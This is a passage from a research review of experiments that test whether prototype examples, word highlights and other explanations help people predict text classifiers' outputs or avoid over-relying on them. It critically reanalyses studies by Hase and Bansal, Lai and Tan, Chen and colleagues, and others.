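People can score well on either test without understanding the classifier. If a classifier labels 95% of reviews correctly, someone who states the true sentiment of each review will agree with it about 95% of the time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed this shortcut by choosing test texts so that the classifier labeled half of them correctly, which means a person who always gives the true sentiment scores 50%.

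An explanation can also reveal the answer if it accompanies the text whose label people have to predict. LIME's display, for instance, shows its linear model's prediction, which usually matches the classifier's. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people therefore see explanations for the texts they study but not for those they are tested on. In the counterfactual test, the explanation is for the original text, whose label people already know.

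The experiment also needs a baseline without explanations, because people can learn about a classifier from texts and its labels alone. Hase and Bansal first measured how well people predicted after studying such texts, then added explanations to the same texts and measured again. They write that no earlier evaluation had included this baseline. It is demanding for prototypes because the labelled texts are already examples of what the classifier does, so prototypes have to teach people more than an ordinary sample of such texts would.

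### Five explanation methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two classifiers. One classifier labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. LIME showed five words (or, for the records, five facts about the person) with their weights. Anchor showed a rule, for example that the presence of a certain word almost guarantees the label. The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that leads to the opposite label. The prototype method showed whichever of the network's learned examples was most similar to the input. The fifth explanation combined the other four.

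The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with a different method and different data. After exclusions, 39 tests with 2,166 responses remained, or only about four tests for each of the ten combinations of method and data.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the classifier's labels, then predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they saw up to 32 inputs with both labels and predicted the output for an edited version of each, first without explanations and then with them. Half of the edits changed the classifier's output.

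Without explanations, students predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly on film reviews and 70.7% on income records. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a change at least that large, in either direction, if the explanations had no effect.

| Explanation | Film reviews, both tests | Income records, both tests | Forward test, both kinds of data | Counterfactual test, both kinds of data |
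| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +0.99 (.834) | +11.25 (.014) | +5.70 (.197) | +5.25 (.309) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (.704) | +5.01 (.234) | +0.86 (.869) | +5.66 (.140) |
| Prototypes | +3.68 (.421) | +1.68 (.711) | −2.64 (.566) | +9.53 (.032) |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (.756) | +5.27 (.271) | −0.92 (.876) | +2.48 (.667) |
| Composite | +3.80 (.486) | +0.33 (.952) | −2.07 (.618) | +7.36 (.122) |

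On film reviews, no method clearly helped. Prototypes did slightly better than LIME, but within the margin of error, prototypes could have lowered accuracy by 6 points or raised it by 13, and LIME could have lowered it by about 9 or raised it by about 11.

### How much the prototype result supports

The 9.53-point gain in the counterfactual test is the best experimental evidence here that prototypes help people predict a classifier. Hase and Bansal conclude that their prototype method does "reliably well" on counterfactual tests with both kinds of data, film reviews and income records. But they report results by kind of data or by kind of test, not for each combination of the two. The significant gain therefore pools film reviews with income records, and the published figures don't show how much of it came from text.

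It also doesn't show that prototypes beat LIME. Students gained 4.3 points more with prototypes than with LIME in the counterfactual test, but 8.3 points less in the forward test. The change for each method in each test has a margin of error of at least 8.5 points, so neither difference is convincing. Across all responses, students gained about 3 points with prototypes and between 5 and 6 with LIME, mostly because LIME worked well on income records.

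Two of the table's 20 comparisons have a p-value below .05. If no explanation had any effect, about one would by chance. The comparisons also overlap, since every response counts once under its kind of data and once under its kind of test. A common correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below .0025, and both p-values are well above that.

Practice may account for part of the gain too. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations alone, but students answered the same items twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations. In the counterfactual test, scores rose with all five methods, by about 6 points on average. In the forward test, the average change was close to zero. Explanations of every kind may help with counterfactuals, or people may do better when they consider the same edited sentence again. If the average gain came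 from this repetition, the benefit specific to prototypes would be nearer 3 points than 9.5.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the examples. The prototype display also showed weights for up to six words, which measured how much each word contributed to the similarity between the input and the prototype. No group saw the examples alone, so the experiment compared LIME's word weights with a combination of examples and word weights.

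The prototypes also came from a different network. LIME explained an ordinary classifier, while Hase and Bansal trained a separate prototype network, which has 40 prototypes for each sentiment and gives an input the label of its nearest prototype. The two networks were almost equally accurate on film reviews (80.9% and 80.6%), but they could still disagree about individual reviews. The prototype group therefore either predicted a different network from the LIME group or saw explanations of a network it wasn't predicting. In both cases, the groups differed in more than the type of explanation they saw.

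### One item that worked and one that did not

In one example from the counterfactual test, the classifier had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. It also labelled the edited version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", as positive. Among students given LIME or prototype explanations, three of six answers were correct before they saw the explanations and five of six afterwards.

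LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative weight of 0.23. A student could work out that the positive words were still there and that "bothers" was a reasonable substitute for "sucks". The prototype was "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", with "but" and "funny" marked as important in the input. The prototype matches the input well because both sentences admit a fault and then offer faint praise. It conveys something about the sentence's structure that LIME's weights leave out. But a student didn't need the structure to get this item right, and the evidence consists of two extra correct answers.

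The other item originally read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the classifier labelled as positive. The edited version read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the label changed to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after students saw explanations, and no explanation method improved accuracy over the first round. The prototype was a sentence praising a first-time director for handling the "sappier elements" of his screenplay, and no word scored highly enough to appear beside it. Students could not tell why this sentence was the closest match or which edit would undo the match.

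LIME also failed. Three of its five words were among those that changed, but all five had weights below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. A student who trusted those weights would have expected the label to stay positive.

The edits come from a program that replaces words with others that have similar embeddings, which can produce phrases no reviewer would write, such as "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defend using these odd sentences because they want to cover all of a classifier's behaviour, and it has to label them too. Using them seems to matter more for prototypes than for word weights, because people compare two texts by their meaning and have little to compare when a sentence has no clear meaning.

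### Ratings did not predict success

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". On film reviews, LIME averaged 4.78, the composite display 4.47, prototypes 4.45, and Anchor and the decision boundary method just below 4. On income records, prototypes had the lowest average, at 4.20.

High ratings did not clearly go with correct predictions. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range includes zero, though Hase and Bansal say they haven't ruled out a relationship. The composite display was among the best rated for both kinds of data but did not clearly improve predictions for either. Studies that only ask people which explanation they prefer may therefore reveal little about what those people have understood.

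### Proto-lm's test and its labelled prototypes

Xie and colleagues compared prototypes with word weights more directly, and prototypes did better. They asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to reproduce proto-lm's decisions on two tasks. In SST-2, the classifier labels film review excerpts as positive or negative, and in QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Three workers judged each example, and the prototype experiments used 50 examples from each task.

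| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Five nearest prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

Guided backpropagation is another way to weight words by gradients. The lead over LIME is small, at 2.7 points. With 50 examples and three workers, there would be 150 answers for each figure, and the gap would be four answers. Some of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number out of 150, so this comparison may have used more examples, but even with twice as many answers, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

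Workers also saw the explanations alongside the items they were tested on. In the sample questionnaire for prototypes, workers see the review "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002" and have to say how the model classified it. Below it are the five nearest prototypes, all labeled positive, and the instructions say that the model made its decision by matching the review with these five. A worker could answer "positive" just by counting the labels, without reading any of the reviews, so a correct answer doesn't show that the worker knows how the classifier will treat the next review.

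The word-weight questionnaire also reveals a lot about the answer, because it colours positive words green and negative words red. But workers in that group had to choose "the primary sentiment that is expressed" by the review, with no mention of a model, while the instructions for the prototype group directed workers to the model's decision. If the network misclassified a review, workers in the word-weight group who understood the review correctly would have lost a point for following their instructions. This difference in wording alone could produce a gap of two or three points.

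Xie and colleagues also don't describe balancing the number of right and wrong outputs, and they chose their most accurate networks for the test. The best one on SST-2 was right 97.0% of the time. If the tested reviews were typical, a careful reader with no explanation would have agreed with it more often than the workers who saw the nearest prototypes did.

The result for random prototypes is therefore very strange. At 42.3%, workers did worse than chance on reviews whose sentiment most people can recognise. The random prototypes had probably misled them. In a sample questionnaire from the part of the study that measured accuracy, workers read that the model had matched the review with texts it considers similar, followed by five random reviews with conflicting labels. The nearest prototypes easily beat this baseline, but showing no explanation would beat it too. Xie and colleagues also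 tested workers without explanations, but they based their conclusion on the comparison with random prototypes.

In another condition, workers saw both the prototypes and the model's decision. Their accuracy against the true labels fell slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to workers copying the model's mistakes.

### Highlights on the tested text

An earlier experiment also showed explanations with the test items, but it included many wrong outputs. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed crowdworkers a film review or newsgroup post with 10 or 20 highlighted words and asked them to guess a neural network's label. The highlights came from LIME, deleting each word in turn, gradients, or random choice. More than 400 workers took part for each kind of text, giving 15,300 answers in total.

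On film reviews, workers correctly guessed 52.2% of the network's labels with random highlights, 85.1% with LIME's best version and 86.8% with the deletion method. On newsgroup posts, the figures were 61.6%, 76.1% and 74.4%. The advantage over random highlights was largest when the network had labelled a positive review negative. Most workers shown ten random highlights judged the review itself, so only 35.5% of guesses matched the network's error, compared with 78.1% when the ten words were chosen by deletion.

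People evidently learn a great deal from word weights about the decision being explained. In a further test, Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones, and workers' accuracy fell as the number of random words grew. But the method highlighted only words that supported the predicted label. If "funniest" and "hilarious" are highlighted in a disappointed review of a Steve Martin film, workers can infer from the highlights that the network called it positive, but they may have learned nothing that would help with another review.

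Some highlights still misled workers. The network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with praise, and most workers guessed wrong when those words were among the highlights for a negative review that it had classified as positive. Nguyen suggests adding influential training documents to such explanations. This is a sensible use of examples, because several favourable reviews that mention Quentin Tarantino would explain a highlight that makes no sense by itself.

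Nguyen also compared the workers' accuracy with an automatic deletion test similar to comprehensiveness. On film reviews, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the type of output. For one group of newsgroup posts, the correlation was negative. Explanations that do well in a deletion test are therefore only somewhat more likely to help people.

### Learning to change the classifier's output

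In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) showed no explanations with the tested items and gave people much more opportunity to learn. Their classifiers labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People make this distinction correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with almost 90% for the classifiers, so participants had few expectations to rely on.

The 173 participants, about 25 in each group, worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label, then edited the text to make the classifier less confident without changing the experience the review described. During training they saw word weights, which updated along with the label and the confidence as they typed. The weights were not shown during testing. One test review followed every two training reviews, because some of Hase and Bansal's students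 had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

Word weights did not improve the guesses. With a BERT classifier, participants guessed 57.1% of labels correctly without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. The second classifier was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word. Participants guessed 54.5% of its labels correctly when they saw the true weights, compared with 53.1% without them. The true weights are an exactly faithful explanation, so a lack of faithfulness can't have been the problem. Participants may have been unable to add up dozens of small weights in their heads.

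The type of explanation did matter in the editing task. Participants without explanations reduced BERT's confidence on test reviews by 9.2 points on average. The reduction was 6.1 points for those who had trained with LIME and 10.4 for those who had trained with integrated gradients, neither reliably different from 9.2. Another group saw highlights and a list of the 20 words most typical of each label, both from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. This group reduced confidence by 23.6 points and changed BERT's label for 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for participants without explanations.

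People can therefore learn something useful about a classifier from words if they see which words matter in general, not just in one review. Highlights from the same linear model without the list gave a smaller benefit of 5 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. A small prototype network also has a fixed list that a reader could study, such as the ten reviews in Proto-Trex. Showing people all ten prototypes with their class weights would be the closest equivalent to the word list. Hase and Bansal's students saw only the prototype nearest to each input.

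The experiment did not include prototypes, but it shows that seeing many labelled examples is not enough to make a classifier predictable. Participants made about 7.5 edits to each review and so saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts, yet the group without explanations guessed little better than chance. Well-chosen prototypes might do better, because these texts were mostly variants of 30 reviews, not typical cases that the classifier had matched to the input.

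### Newer studies with people

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECO-Concept, a classifier that learns 20 concepts and explains a decision by highlighting the words that belong to each. During training, one language model describes a concept from ten texts that express it strongly, and another uses the description to highlight the concept in new texts. Training penalises differences between these highlights and the classifier's own. The paper reports a forward simulation experiment, in which people predict the classifier's output, and presents this as evidence that hard-to-understand concepts reduce trust. Each concept is a learned vector, like a prototype, but the reader sees highlighted words instead of a matching text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of examples.

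*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a study of counterfactual simulation with 28 volunteers, all university students with good English. The explanations were justifications that language models wrote for their own answers to yes-or-no questions, rather than word weights or prototypes.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to make the predictions instead. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for such tests, presents them as a way to run much larger experiments and to motivate later studies with people, not as a replacement for those studies.

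One result from this approach favours longer units of text. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted another model's answers to counterfactual questions. Among explanations based on weights, naming the most important sentence of the input improved its predictions most. That sentence is still a highlight rather than a prototype, and whole sentences may be easier for a language model to use for reasons that don't apply to people.

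The same controls matter when a model simulates the participant. Sun also gave this model highlights for the test texts, arguing that highlights add no information because they consist only of words from the input. But the selection of words carries information about the label. Nguyen's workers saw the same reviews under every method, and changing only which words stood out raised their accuracy from 52% to 87%.

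A more basic problem is that a language model may ignore the explanation and classify the text itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this with LIME's word weights, written justifications and concepts, on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time. On several data sets, the language model matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs when given only the label names, without explanations or examples. Always giving the correct label would match only 50%, so the language model must have given the same wrong label as the classifier for at least 40% of the texts the classifier got wrong.

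Adding explanations improved the predictions only slightly for three of the four language models tested, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did not show the same gains. The benefit was clearest on a data set with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where a language model couldn't simply solve the task itself. Explicitly telling a model to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

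Replacing the names of the labels with "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation that merely named the class, for example by linking an anonymous label to "surgeon", then outscored every real method for finding concepts, even though it gave no information about how the classifier decides. Labelled prototypes would be especially prone to this problem, because a participant who saw five complaints from restaurant customers beside "Class 1" would know at once that it means negative, whether or not the classifier relied on those complaints.

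Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) find little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about people, in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They favour also collecting some human answers and using them to correct the simulated ones statistically, under explicit assumptions. To compare prototypes with word weights this way, researchers would still need people to predict the classifier's output for some of the texts shown to the simulated participants, with each kind of explanation.

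## Experiments in which people do the task with help

In prediction experiments, people have to predict the classifier's label even when that label is wrong. Most people who use a text classifier want to know about the text itself, such as whether a hotel review is fake. Other researchers therefore ask people to label the texts themselves, with or without a classifier's help, and compare their answers with the correct labels.

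People can do better in these experiments for several reasons. They may copy the answers of a classifier that is better at the task than they are. The display may teach them the task, as good examples of propaganda would. Or they may understand the classifier well enough to notice when it is wrong. Only the last of these requires understanding the classifier, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that people understand it.

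Copying can easily produce a gain. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and is right for a share $m$ of the texts. People accept a share $r_c$ of its correct answers and a share $r_w$ of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is then

$$a=m\,r_c+(1-m)(1-r_w)$$

The share $r_w$ measures over-reliance, which is accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Sun also counts inappropriately delegating a decision to an AI system. In an invented example, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and people accept 60% of its answers without an explanation and 80% with one, whether those answers are right or wrong. With the explanation, their accuracy rises from 58% to 74%, but they are no better at spotting errors and over-reliance rises by 20 points. If the classifier were right only half the time, the same explanation would leave their accuracy at 50%.

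### Recognising propaganda with ProtoTEx

Das and colleagues tested ProtoTEx with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using 20 sentences from news articles. Ten contained propaganda and ten did not, and ProtoTEx had classified half of each group correctly. The workers read definitions and examples of four propaganda techniques, such as loaded language and exaggeration. Das and colleagues also warned them that the model was wrong half the time. They collected 540 responses but don't report how many workers took part.

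In the main task, workers judged whether each sentence contained propaganda, with the option of saying they had no idea. There were four conditions:

- the sentence alone
- the sentence with five random training examples
- the sentence with five training examples, one for each of the five prototypes that most influenced the decision
- the sentence with those five examples and the model's label

No group saw word weights, and no group saw the model's label without examples.

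Workers were right 59% of the time with the sentence alone and 44% of the time when random examples were added. With prototype examples, accuracy on sentences the model had misclassified was 38%, and it fell to 26% when the label was also shown. On correctly classified sentences, prototype examples improved on the baseline both with and without the label, and accuracy with the label reached 84%.

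Das and colleagues also report results for model accuracies of 50% and 75%, which they obtained by mixing responses to the two kinds of sentence, not by testing other models. At 75%, workers who saw examples and labels were right 67% of the time, which was 8 points above the baseline but below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every label. At 50%, the model's real accuracy on these 20 sentences, they did worse than people who saw no explanation.

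The prototype examples seem to have influenced readers mainly by conveying the model's answer. When the model wrongly calls an ordinary sentence propaganda, the reader sees five real examples of propaganda beside it and may suspect the sentence too. This would explain why accuracy fell 21 points below the baseline even without the label and despite the warning that the model was often wrong.

Das and colleagues conclude that the examples can improve people's performance if the model is accurate enough. The results support this for examples shown with the label, but the label alone might have helped as much. The 84% may also overstate the benefit, since it covers only the sentences that the model got right, while the 59% appears to cover all 20. The sentences that the model got right were probably easier for people too.

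In a second task, workers saw five examples and predicted the model's decision. They were right 50% of the time with prototype examples and 43.3% with random ones, which Das and colleagues take as evidence that prototypes help people understand the model. But the prototypes made people more willing to answer and apparently no more accurate when they did. Workers said they couldn't make a prediction in 8% of cases with prototype examples and 23.3% with random ones. When they did predict, they were right about 54% of the time with prototype examples and 56% with random ones.

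### Examples and highlights for fake hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) included the conditions missing from the ProtoTEx study. Crowdworkers decided whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or written by someone paid to invent them. The linear classifier correctly labelled 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 workers, who each labelled 20 reviews after three practice reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

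One group saw each review with the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted in a single colour. Another saw a heat map, in which darker shades marked heavier weights. Neither display showed which label a word supported. A third group saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive review from the training data. These three kinds of explanation therefore did not reveal the classifier's answer, whereas the ProtoTEx examples probably did. Other groups saw the classifier's label, with or without an explanation.

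| Help | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two examples | 69.7% |
| Label and heat map | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without the label, explanations helped only slightly. The gain was statistically significant for both kinds of highlights but not for examples, although the difference between heat maps and examples was not significant either (p = .069). Workers with examples took the longest, averaging 14.4 minutes. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights helped only because of the practice reviews. In one deceptive practice review, "my" was highlighted many times, and a worker reported looking for the same pattern afterwards. That worker had learned something about deceptive reviews, and perhaps about the classifier too, since the word was highlighted because of its weight in the classifier.

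When shown with the classifier's label, both kinds of explanation raised accuracy considerably, and heat maps again raised it slightly more. The gain probably came mostly from greater trust, since people who are right 51% of the time do better the more often they follow a classifier that is right 87% of the time. Workers who saw a heat map accepted 78.7% of the labels. Even when the highlighted words were random, workers accepted 73.4%, significantly more than with the label alone. Random highlights contain no information about the classifier, so part of the effect of highlights is that a label looks more convincing when anything accompanies it.

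The published totals for heat maps also allow an estimate of over-reliance. Accuracy was 72.5% and overall acceptance was 78.7%. The formula above then implies that workers could hardly tell correct labels from wrong ones, since they accepted about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones.

In all five conditions with labels, workers accepted correct labels more often than wrong ones, but the difference was significant only with the accuracy statement and with random highlights. So neither examples nor real heat maps clearly helped them spot errors.

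Telling people about a classifier's errors may not make them cautious either. Lai and Tan told some workers, falsely, that the classifier was only 50% accurate, and these workers still trusted it more than those who were told nothing about its accuracy. The extra trust disappeared when workers were also told that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times". This may be why the warning in the ProtoTEx study had so little effect.

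*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses data on deceptive texts to estimate how much useful information examples and heat maps add to what people already use in their decisions. Both added a moderate amount. In a study of sentiment classification, explanations added almost no useful information. People can usually tell whether a restaurant review is negative, so an explanation can add little when the aim is to label the review correctly.

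### Quiz players with and without expertise

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) studied Quizbowl, a quiz in which players can interrupt a question as soon as they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five. The computer partner searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the text most relevant to the question so far, and gave the subject of that text as its guess. This is question answering, not classification into a few labels, but the guess is actually based on the retrieved text, much as a wrapper box's prediction is based on the nearest neighbours.

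The interface could show a list of guesses with scores, passages from the retrieved texts (called evidence), and highlights on the words that the question shared with those passages. Feng and Boyd-Graber turned each of these on or off at random, giving eight combinations. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 quiz enthusiasts, who competed against each other, and 600 from 30 crowdworkers, who played alone. They used a regression to separate the effect of each display from the effects of the player's ability and the question's difficulty.

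Highlights improved accuracy most for experts, and evidence improved it most for novices. Only experts gained more from having both. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that novices were overloaded, and that experts know when they can safely look away from the question.

The result for novices is the best evidence in these studies that examples suit people who know little about a task. However, the retrieved passages both contain facts and show how the computer reached its guess. In the published illustration, the evidence panel includes the guess it supports. A novice who learns from it that the Congo River is navigable from Kisangani can answer the question without understanding anything about the search.

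The timing of the answers suggests over-reliance, although Feng and Boyd-Graber don't report accuracy separately for questions on which the computer guessed wrong. Without help, novices interrupted much later than experts. With help, the two groups interrupted at about the same point, but novices were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions. Highlights were the most effective display for getting both groups to answer earlier, which is useful when the computer's guess is right but harmful when it's wrong.

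Evidence could also make experts reject a correct guess. One question described a book whose preface, "Ad Lectorem", was by Andreas Osiander. The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed a passage stating that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". This fits the question, since Osiander wrote the preface. But three experts answered differently, and Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the word "not" confused them.

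### Guessing occupations from biographies

The clearest evidence that examples can reduce over-reliance comes from a small experiment in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). (This is not the Chen who built the bird classifier.) Thirteen people guessed whether the subject of an online biography was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Another 13 guessed people's incomes from census records. Most of the 26 had graduate degrees and had often worked with machine learning.

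Each participant first labelled 16 biographies alone and then labelled the same 16 again with the classifier's answer. For eight biographies, LIME highlighted up to ten words, in red if they supported the answer and in blue if they opposed it. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar biographies from the training data, each with its true occupation and the classifier's prediction. Participants talked through their reasoning as they worked.

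Accuracy was 60.0% without help, 64.4% with highlights and 71.2% with examples. Only the gain from examples was significant (p = .04), and Chen and colleagues advise caution with their p-values because the sample is small. The classifier was wrong on 6 of the 16 biographies by design. Their breakdown of the answers shows what happened on those:

| Classifier's answer | Answers per display | Right before, then with highlights | Right before, then with examples |
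| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 39 | 17, then 9 | 20, then 19 |
| Right | 65 | 47, then 58 | 41, then 55 |
| All | 104 | 64, then 67 | 61, then 74 |

When the classifier was wrong, people were right 23% of the time with highlights and 49% with examples. Highlights led many people to abandon a correct answer, while examples left the number of correct answers almost unchanged. The results for incomes were similar, at 18% with highlights and 38% with examples.

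When the classifier was wrong, people gave ten more correct answers with examples than with highlights, but when it was right they gave three fewer. The overall result therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Chen and colleagues deliberately included many texts that it got wrong, so its accuracy was 62.5% in the experiment, compared with 75.4% on ordinary test data. If people had responded in the same way at 75.4%, they would have scored about 73% with highlights and 76% with examples, and the classifier alone would have done about as well as people with examples. Above an accuracy of about 85%, people would have scored higher with highlights.

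Chen and colleagues emphasise that people given examples outperformed both unaided people and the classifier, a result called complementary performance. This is true for their 16 biographies but probably wouldn't hold for an ordinary sample.

The experiment also lacks a condition in which people see the classifier's prediction without an explanation, so the fall from 17 correct answers to 9 could come from the highlights or from the prediction itself. Lai and Tan's results suggest that both contribute, since showing the prediction alone had a large effect and even random highlights made people trust it more.

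### How examples warn readers

Chen and colleagues used the recordings to find out why people overruled the classifier. People who were shown similar biographies as examples often noticed that the classifier had mislabelled those too. When it had mislabelled both examples, participants were right in 9 of 10 cases. Two mislabelled examples were also a reliable sign of an error, because they never appeared when the classifier's answer was correct.

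But the warning appeared for only 10 of the 39 wrong answers. In another 16 cases, the classifier had labelled both neighbours correctly, and people gave the right occupation in only 6 of them. Seeing a close match that the classifier labelled correctly can evidently lead people to accept a wrong answer, as the prototype examples did in the ProtoTEx study. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that examples reduce over-reliance mainly when they show the classifier's mistakes.

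A reader might benefit as much from being told in one sentence that the classifier was wrong on both of the most similar texts. Chen and colleagues did not test this, so we don't know how much people gained from reading the biographies. Participants did sometimes learn from the biographies. One rejected the answer "teacher" because the biography resembled two professors' biographies that also mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. Another recognised an organisation from an example and changed a first guess of psychologist to teacher. However, they were learning about the task, which would help with any classifier.

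Examples also seem to interfere less with people's own judgement. Highlights lie on top of the text, and one participant complained that they made people "think less". In 4 of the 10 cases where someone gave up a correct answer after seeing highlights, the person disagreed with the highlights but still accepted the classifier's answer. An example sits beside the text, so people can read the text first. Excluding the ten cases with two mislabelled neighbours, people with examples went from 12 correct answers out of 29 to 10 when the classifier was wrong, a much smaller fall than with highlights.

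The choice of examples may explain why the studies disagree. Lai and Tan always showed one genuine and one deceptive review, so the labels couldn't indicate whether the classifier was reliable. Chen and colleagues offer the same explanation for an experiment by Wang and Yin, who found no advantage for examples over word-weight-style explanations. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, always one from the predicted class and one from another.

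This is especially a problem for prototype networks. Their top prototypes normally support the predicted label, so when the network is wrong, its examples support the error. The only sign of error the examples can give is a poor match with the text. Chen and colleagues describe an image experiment by Kim and colleagues in which prototypes reduced over-reliance compared with other explanations, but participants had to rate how similar the prototypes were to the image. People who are not asked to rate similarity may not check it, and texts take longer to compare than images.

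Designers could add the missing warning by showing how often the network was right on held-out texts that matched the same prototype. A display of matching training texts would rarely contain a mistake, because many neural classifiers label almost all of their training data correctly.

### Newer experiments

Recent experiments have added little to the comparison between examples and highlights. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) repeats the occupation and income tasks with AI models in place of people, giving them either highlights or two nearest neighbours as help. The models identified most occupations correctly without help, which left little room for improvement. The main analysis therefore uses only the income task, so it doesn't show whether the result for biographies would replicate.

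*ExaGPT* (2025) describes a detector of machine-written text that compares phrases in a document with similar phrases from known sources. Participants see the detector's verdict with these phrases and judge whether the verdict is correct, so the experiment directly measures whether they over-rely on the detector by accepting wrong verdicts. The display also shows how many of the similar phrases came from people and how many from language models, so it can include evidence against the verdict, which a prototype network's top matches usually lack.

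More recent experiments use written explanations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares them with highlights for judging feedback from tutors, and *Show me the evidence* (2026) examines how explanations and evidence affect people's use of AI predictions in fact-checking. Neither paper studies examples of earlier decisions.

*The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports an experiment in which people classified news articles, saw an AI system's label with a brief or detailed explanation, and could then change their answer. In the 144 decisions where people first disagreed with the AI, the odds of moving towards its answer were 4.4 times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.1). This estimate adjusts for whether the AI agreed with the reference label, so the difference is not simply due to the AI being right more often in one condition. People's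 confidence didn't change measurably. Examples also add detail to an answer, and may persuade people in the same way.

### Comparison with the prediction experiments

Random examples misled people about propaganda, as they had misled people in Xie and colleagues' test of proto-lm, so they are too easy a baseline for prototypes in both designs.

People also learned little about fake hotel reviews from highlights in either design. Lai and Tan's workers detected fake reviews only slightly better with highlights, and word weights similarly did not help Arora and colleagues' participants predict a classifier's labels.

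The scores aren't comparable, because the two designs reward opposite responses when the classifier is wrong. Nguyen's highlights helped workers predict a network's labels even for positive film reviews that the network had labelled negative. If Nguyen had asked for the true sentiment, the same answers would have counted as over-reliance. Highlights may have done well in Nguyen's experiment and poorly in Chen and colleagues' experiment for the same reason, which is that they make the classifier's answer easy to see and hard to ignore. An experimenter could separate understanding from persuasion by asking for both the classifier's label and the true one, since someone who understands an error should be able to give both.

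Examples produced a significant gain in both Chen and colleagues' experiment and Hase and Bansal's, but the two results are hard to combine. The classifier's mistakes often led Chen and colleagues' participants to overrule it, and Hase and Bansal's prototypes came with no record of such mistakes.

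## How people read and rate the explanations

People can misread even a faithful explanation. They may judge a highlighted word's importance by its length, its meaning or the words beside it, as well as by its colour. They may also find a prototype fitting for a reason that did not affect the classifier's decision. Some studies measure how people perceive explanations without asking them to predict a label or do the classifier's task.

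### How important a highlighted word looks

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews. Each word had a red background, deeper for larger weights. Workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged the sentence's sentiment.

The researchers chose the word weights at random instead of taking them from a real model, so that any word could have any shade. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each factor's influence on the ratings and allows for people who rate everything high or low. If people went only by the colour, the curves for all the other factors would be flat.

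Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind longer words. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually during the session. They also depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, and one worker said they rated "Best" low because the other words were darker.

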